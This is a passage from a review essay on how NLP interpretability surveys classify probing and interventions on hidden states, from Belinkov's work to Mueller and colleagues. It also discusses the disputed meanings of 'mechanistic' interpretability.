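These techniques do not include probing. The closest thing to an intervention is input perturbation, in which researchers change the text and observe the output without editing any hidden state.

The omission makes sense for this kind of user. Someone who asks why a classifier rated a review negative can learn something from a list of influential words, but little from the finding that BERT's middle layers encode syntax. Because the selection excluded most work on what models represent, however, the figure of 46 local explanations in 50 papers does not describe research on language models as a whole. In the 2021 article on probing, Belinkov kept the two literatures separate, referring readers to the 2019 survey for analysis methods and to Danilevsky and colleagues for explanation methods.

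### Whether probing is local or global

Later authors placed probing in different parts of the classification of explanations. In *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) cover only local methods and, like Danilevsky and colleagues, have users without technical expertise in mind. They still include probing, which they describe as examining a model's internal states when it receives certain inputs, as one of three types of local method. The other two are scores for input features and explanations that a model writes in ordinary language.

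Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, classify probing as a global explanation. They start from Miller's argument, based on the social sciences, that a good explanation selects one or two causes from a possibly infinite number. They therefore sort methods by what they communicate to a person. They add the *class explanation*, which concerns one of the model's output classes, between local and global explanations. Within these levels, they order methods roughly from concrete, such as highlighting the words that led to a prediction, to abstract. Probes come near the abstract end, in a category named "linguistic information".

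Madsen and colleagues' scheme separates probes from interventions on hidden states. It classes the natural indirect effect, a measure from causal mediation analysis, as a class explanation in a category for concepts. The scheme sorts methods by what they communicate, regardless of whether they test what the model uses. Madsen and colleagues even describe the "linguistic information" category as answering what linguistic information the model uses, which a probe alone cannot show. They warn, however, that more abstract explanations, though typically easier to understand, may reflect the model's behaviour less closely.

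Madsen and colleagues also use "probe" more broadly than most authors. Their *behavioural probes* need only the model's output, so comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" would presumably count as one. Their *structural probes* use internal information, a broader category than Hewitt and Manning's method of the same name.

Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, focus mainly on search engines, where a local explanation might account for why one document ranks above another. They classify each method by whether it uses the model's internal structure (*model-aware*), whether the model is understandable by design or needs a separate explanation afterwards (*post-hoc*), whether the explanation is local or global, and what form it takes. In the current version of the survey, which covers work up to 2025,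 they call probing a "model-aware method for providing global, post-hoc explanations". They add that a probe on the second-to-last layer alone may broadly count as model-agnostic, although reading that layer still requires access to the model's internals. Their criteria cover changes to the input, such as editing a search query until two documents swap places, but not changes to hidden states.

Both labels for probing, local and global, are defensible, though neither quite fits the definition its authors give. Probing is local in that a trained probe gives a separate answer for each input, such as classifying the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" as plural. It is global in that a probe's reported accuracy is an average over many sentences and describes the model in general. But Luo and colleagues define a local method as one that explains a decision, and Saha and colleagues say that a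 global explanation should apply to all or most pairs of inputs and outputs. A probe's accuracy concerns hidden states and linguistic labels, not the model's outputs. The distinction between local and global was designed for explanations of a model's behaviour, which a probe does not provide.

Belinkov's article defines probing by its components (the original model, the probe and their two datasets) rather than by this distinction. It then adds components that researchers introduced to answer objections, including the hidden state after an intervention. Interventions therefore count as an extension of probing only when they involve a probe. Belinkov excludes other interventions in a footnote, citing the studies by Lakretz and colleagues and by Vig and colleagues as examples.

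This boundary separates very similar experiments. Giulianelli and colleagues changed the states of an LSTM and measured its choice of verb, as did Lakretz and colleagues. The article includes the first study because a probe's gradient determined the edit. It omits the second because Lakretz and colleagues switched off units one at a time, although they also used a probe to find candidates for the unit that controls the others. The article also includes CausaLM, although it retrains the model, which ordinary probing never does. Belinkov's scope is convenient for reviewing one method, but a reader who wants all the evidence on how a network handles agreement needs other sources too.

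### What a model encodes and why it makes a prediction

Lyu and colleagues begin their survey by dividing research on explaining language models into work on what knowledge a model encodes and work on why it makes certain predictions. They put probing in the first group, along with behavioural tests, visualisation and information-theoretic measures such as description length. They warn that a model doesn't necessarily use the information it encodes, citing Ravichander and colleagues.

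Their survey then covers more than 110 methods that address the second question, in five families. Some methods look for similar training examples, some analyse neurons or attention weights, and some trace a prediction back through the network with gradients or related rules. A fourth family consists of counterfactual interventions, and the fifth of models that explain themselves. Interventions on hidden states and changes to the input text both belong to the fourth family, because both ask what the model would have done if something had been different. Within interventions on the model, Lyu and colleagues distinguish what researchers change and whether they erase it or give it another value:

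| | Erase | Change |
|---|---|---|
| **Single neurons** | Setting one hidden unit to zero | Causal mediation analysis of gender bias |
| **Representation of a feature** | Amnesic probing, CausaLM | AlterRep, counterfactual embeddings |

The survey excludes probing, but three of the four methods in the bottom row train probes on the original model's states and use them to make the edit.

Lyu and colleagues judge methods by their faithfulness, and they do not assume that causal interventions are faithful. They point out that CausaLM, unlike amnesic probing, had been validated on cases where the right answer was known. They also ask whether a language model would still be a language model if all its syntax were erased. If not, its behaviour after erasure may reveal little about the original model.

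Two more of their objections apply to changes in the text as well as in the model. One is that some features can replace each other, as redundant attention heads can. For example, masking only "mediocre" or only "bad" in "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad" probably leaves the predicted sentiment negative.

The other objection, which they take from De Cao and colleagues, is *hindsight bias*. A model may have used some information even if its output stays the same when that information is removed. Suppose a model has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph, and a researcher masks everything except the answer. The model will then certainly give the right answer, but it may still have used the rest of the paragraph to find that answer originally.

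Ferrando and colleagues divide the field differently, into methods for finding the words and components responsible for a model's prediction (*behaviour localisation*) and methods for finding out what information those components extract and process (*information decoding*). They argue that a full understanding of a prediction requires both. In their opening example, a model continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" instead of "have". A localisation method might identify an attention head that moves information from "report" to the end of the phrase, and a decoding method might identify that information as grammatical number.

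In this division, localisation includes activation patching, circuits and distributed alignment search (DAS). Decoding includes probes, sparse autoencoders and methods that apply the model's own output matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. It also includes concept erasure and steering, because these use directions that represent features. Both halves therefore contain interventions. DAS could just as well belong to decoding, since it tests what a subspace represents. The division helps a reader choose a tool for a question about one prediction, but it doesn't show which tools provide causal evidence.

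### The meanings of "mechanistic"

Ferrando and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as a subfield that reverse-engineers neural networks into algorithms a person can understand. Other authors use the term for much more or much less than this. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four meanings in use:

| Meaning | What it covers | Whether an ordinary probing study qualifies |
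|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model | No |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's activations or weights | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Research from the mechanistic interpretability community | Only if its authors belong to that community |
| Broad cultural | All research on interpretability, especially of language models | Yes |

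Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate the narrow technical meaning with the *induction head*, which helps a model continue "ABABA" with "B". Some attention heads find an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that followed it. Some researchers want an even stricter definition, under which an explanation must cover the entire causal path from input to output. Describing induction heads would then not be enough, because the explanation would also have to cover how the model detects the repeating pattern and how it produces "B" after finding the earlier one. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this definition would exclude most early work that carried the label.

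They trace the cultural meanings to the history of two groups. Researchers in natural language processing had published analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks since at least 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in 2018, and in 2020 the main conference in computational linguistics gave interpretability its own track. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in 2020. The posts were about image networks, where saliency maps were the dominant kind of explanation, and Olah wanted a name that distinguished the analysis of circuits from them.

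In 2021, members of this team who had moved to Anthropic turned to language models. Their approach had been new in computer vision, but in language research it continued existing work on probes, neurons and attention heads. It attracted many people from outside the field, often because they feared that language models posed an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, where few language researchers saw them. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous AI capabilities.

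When the newcomers began to publish at conferences, language researchers complained that their papers ignored earlier work. Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". By then, it had become hard to draw a technical boundary between mechanistic and other work. In a popular guide from 2022, Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not ROME, a fact-editing method that relies on activation patching. Nanda also credited patching to the 2022 ROME paper, although Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both used it in 2020. Many language researchers have since adopted the label "mechanistic", which Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute partly to the students, grants and attention it attracts.

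Saphra and Wiegreffe presented their account at the BlackboxNLP workshop, where one of the two groups meets, and their evidence for the quarrel consists largely of social media posts. But they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda, and the publication dates support their main point about precedence. Their comparison of methods is also persuasive. They describe sparse autoencoders as unsupervised linear probes and argue that they are open to old criticisms of probing, such as the lack of causal evidence. Sparse autoencoders did no better than simple probes in the later benchmarks, which suggests that the comparison was apt.

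### Sorting by linguistic level and by causal unit

The two most recent of these surveys organise the field very differently. López-Otal and colleagues wanted to know what transformers have learned about language, so they sorted 160 studies by linguistic level: syntax, morphology, lexical semantics and discourse. They recorded each study's method, such as probing, embedding analysis or ablation, as one of several attributes. In this scheme, probing and interventions are alternative sources of evidence about the same linguistic question.

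The survey covers only studies that examine the internals of a pretrained model without changing its weights. This excludes behavioural tests and studies of fine-tuned models or chatbots. It also excludes CausaLM and all the work on agreement in LSTMs, including the early interventions by Giulianelli and colleagues and by Lakretz and colleagues.

Their selection procedure may also have favoured some methods. A keyword search in Google Scholar returned about 5,580 articles. After removing those with fewer than three citations, they kept the highest-ranked articles for each year, 876 in all. Two people then judged whether each article dealt with linguistic knowledge inside a model. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.56, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, so even the boundaries of the subject were evidently open to interpretation. This screening left 277 articles,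 and a closer reading reduced them to the final 160.

The search terms included "probe" but no word for ablation, patching or circuits, although "interpret" and "explain" would have caught many papers on those methods. A rule about preprints may have mattered more. If Google Scholar listed an article on a preprint server, the authors kept it only if it had also appeared in the main archive of computational linguistics papers. This rule could exclude an article from a machine learning conference if Google Scholar listed the preprint, and Saphra and Wiegreffe report that mechanistic interpretability researchers prefer such conferences. The survey is therefore a more reliable guide to which methods are common in computational linguistics than in research on language models in general.

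Mueller and colleagues instead sort studies by their *mediator*, the unit inside the model that a study treats as a cause of the output. They object that earlier surveys group studies by method and so separate some that analyse the same kind of unit. The search for a circuit and the search for a named variable may both operate on attention heads, for example, and then both have to cope with heads that serve several functions. The scheme has three main types of mediator:

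| Mediator | How researchers search for it | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole layer, or its attention or feed-forward output | Testing each one; probes | There are few to test | It carries too much information to interpret |
| A neuron, an attention head or a set of either | Testing each one; optimisation | It is already part of the model | It often has several functions, and there are too many sets to test |
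| A direction or subspace that combines neurons | Probes, DAS, sparse autoencoders | It is precise and often easier to interpret | The search needs training and may find something the model does not use |

A whole layer explains little because all the information in the model has to pass through it. If researchers replace every hidden state in a layer with those from another input, the output is the same as if they had changed the input. A layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of neurons, which is too many to test exhaustively. For a GPT-2 XL hidden state, which contains 1,600 numbers, the count has 482 digits. There are infinitely many possible directions, so researchers can only find them by training something, such as a probe.

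In this scheme, probing is a supervised search for a mediator. A probe finds a candidate direction, and an intervention can then measure that direction's indirect effect. Mueller and colleagues warn that many such candidates are false positives.

They judge a mediator by four criteria:

- *Sparsity*: it involves as little of the model as possible.
- *Generality*: it accounts for behaviour on as wide a range of inputs as possible.
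- *Selectivity*: it explains the phenomenon of interest and little else.
- *Faithfulness*: it stays true to the original model.

Selectivity here differs from Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. The four criteria often conflict. A whole layer scores well for generality but badly for sparsity, while a direction scores well for sparsity but may be less faithful because finding it depends on training. Researchers often measure faithfulness, but they test generality less often because doing so requires inputs unlike the original ones. They seldom measure selectivity because they assume that a sparse and faithful explanation will also be selective, though the side effects of DAS on RAVEL give reason to doubt this.

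The right mediator also depends on the goal. If researchers want to explain a behaviour but have no hypothesis, they need an explanation that people can understand, and Mueller and colleagues suggest starting with directions found without labels. If researchers already have a hypothesis, they need to test whether changing part of the proposed mechanism changes the output as predicted, and Mueller and colleagues suggest DAS and related methods. If researchers only want to locate an ability or edit the model, whole layers may be enough.

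Mueller and colleagues present these suggestions as hypotheses based on recent evidence. Probing is not their top choice for either of the first two goals, but the selectivity of probe directions in CausalGym is some reason to rate it higher.

The main advantage of sorting by mediator is that probing and intervention have separate roles, with probing used to find a candidate mediator and intervention used to test it. The drawback is that a probe's result has no value in this scheme until an intervention has tested it. A linguist who asks whether grammar can be learned from text alone may need to know only that a trained model encodes syntax and an untrained one does not, whether or not the trained model uses that syntax.

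When the field began also depends on how it is defined. Mueller and colleagues count as mechanistic any study that aims to understand, explain or modify a network's behaviour by examining its internal components. They therefore suggest that the first such study was arguably a 1986 paper, published 34 years before Olah's term appeared in public. In that paper, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams introduced the standard method for training neural networks and inspected the weights of a small one.

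### Why the classifications differ

| Survey | What it sorts by | Where it puts probing | Where it puts interventions on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Glass, 2019 | Analysis methods, mainly for what a model encodes | Within its main subject | Not a main division |
| Danilevsky and colleagues, 2020 | Technique and presentation | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Luo and colleagues, 2021 | Type of local explanation | Local | No separate category |
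| Madsen and colleagues, 2021 | What the explanation communicates | Global, "linguistic information" | Class explanation, "concepts" |
| Belinkov, 2021 | Components of a probing study | The whole subject | Included if they involve a probe |
| Saha and colleagues, 2022 | Access, timing, scope and form | Global, post-hoc and model-aware | No separate category |
| Lyu and colleagues, 2024 | Family of explanation method | Out of scope, as work on what a model encodes | Counterfactual intervention |
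| Ferrando and colleagues, 2024 | Locating behaviour or decoding information | Decoding | Both halves |
| López-Otal and colleagues, 2025 | Linguistic level | One source of evidence | Another source of evidence |
| Mueller and colleagues, 2026 | Causal unit and how researchers search for it | A supervised search for a unit | The test of a unit |

The intended audience explains some of the differences between surveys, but not all. Danilevsky et al. and Luo et al. both have ordinary users in mind, yet only Luo et al. include probing.

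A survey's treatment of probing depends more on what its authors want to explain. Surveys of methods for explaining predictions either exclude probing or have difficulty placing it, because a probe does not involve the model's prediction. Surveys of what models know can place it easily. Mueller and colleagues want to explain the mechanism that connects input and output, so they need both probes and interventions.

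Some of the remaining disagreement comes from whether surveys sort studies by method or by unit. Suppose one team finds a direction for grammatical number with a probe and another finds the same direction with DAS. Ferrando and colleagues would put the two studies in different halves of the field. Mueller and colleagues would treat them as studies of the same kind of mediator that differ only in search method.

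Surveys classify amnesic probing differently. Elazar and colleagues used probes to erase properties from BERT and measured the effect on its predictions. Belinkov treats this as an improvement to probing. Lyu and colleagues treat it as a counterfactual intervention, so they include it in a survey that excludes probing. Ferrando and colleagues discuss it under information decoding, although it measures a change in behaviour. Mueller and colleagues cite it with studies of whole layers, with studies of directions, and with supervised probing. All three placements fit their scheme because the experiment uses probes to find directions and erases those directions from a layer's entire output.

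The other classifications do not settle where amnesic probing belongs either. Danilevsky and colleagues' definitions would exclude it because it concerns a model's general behaviour. Under Luo and colleagues' definitions, it would be hard to call local because its result is an average over many predictions. It is better suited than an ordinary probe to Madsen and colleagues' question about what linguistic information a model uses. Saha and colleagues' criteria would give it the same three labels as an ordinary probe, even though only amnesic probing tests whether the model uses the information.

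The word "mechanistic" is no more informative. Amnesic probing is used to make causal claims about a model's internal representations, so it arguably meets the narrow technical definition, but it came from language researchers outside the community that adopted the name. Researchers in that community routinely call work mechanistic even when it only involves training a sparse autoencoder and labeling its features, without any causal claim.
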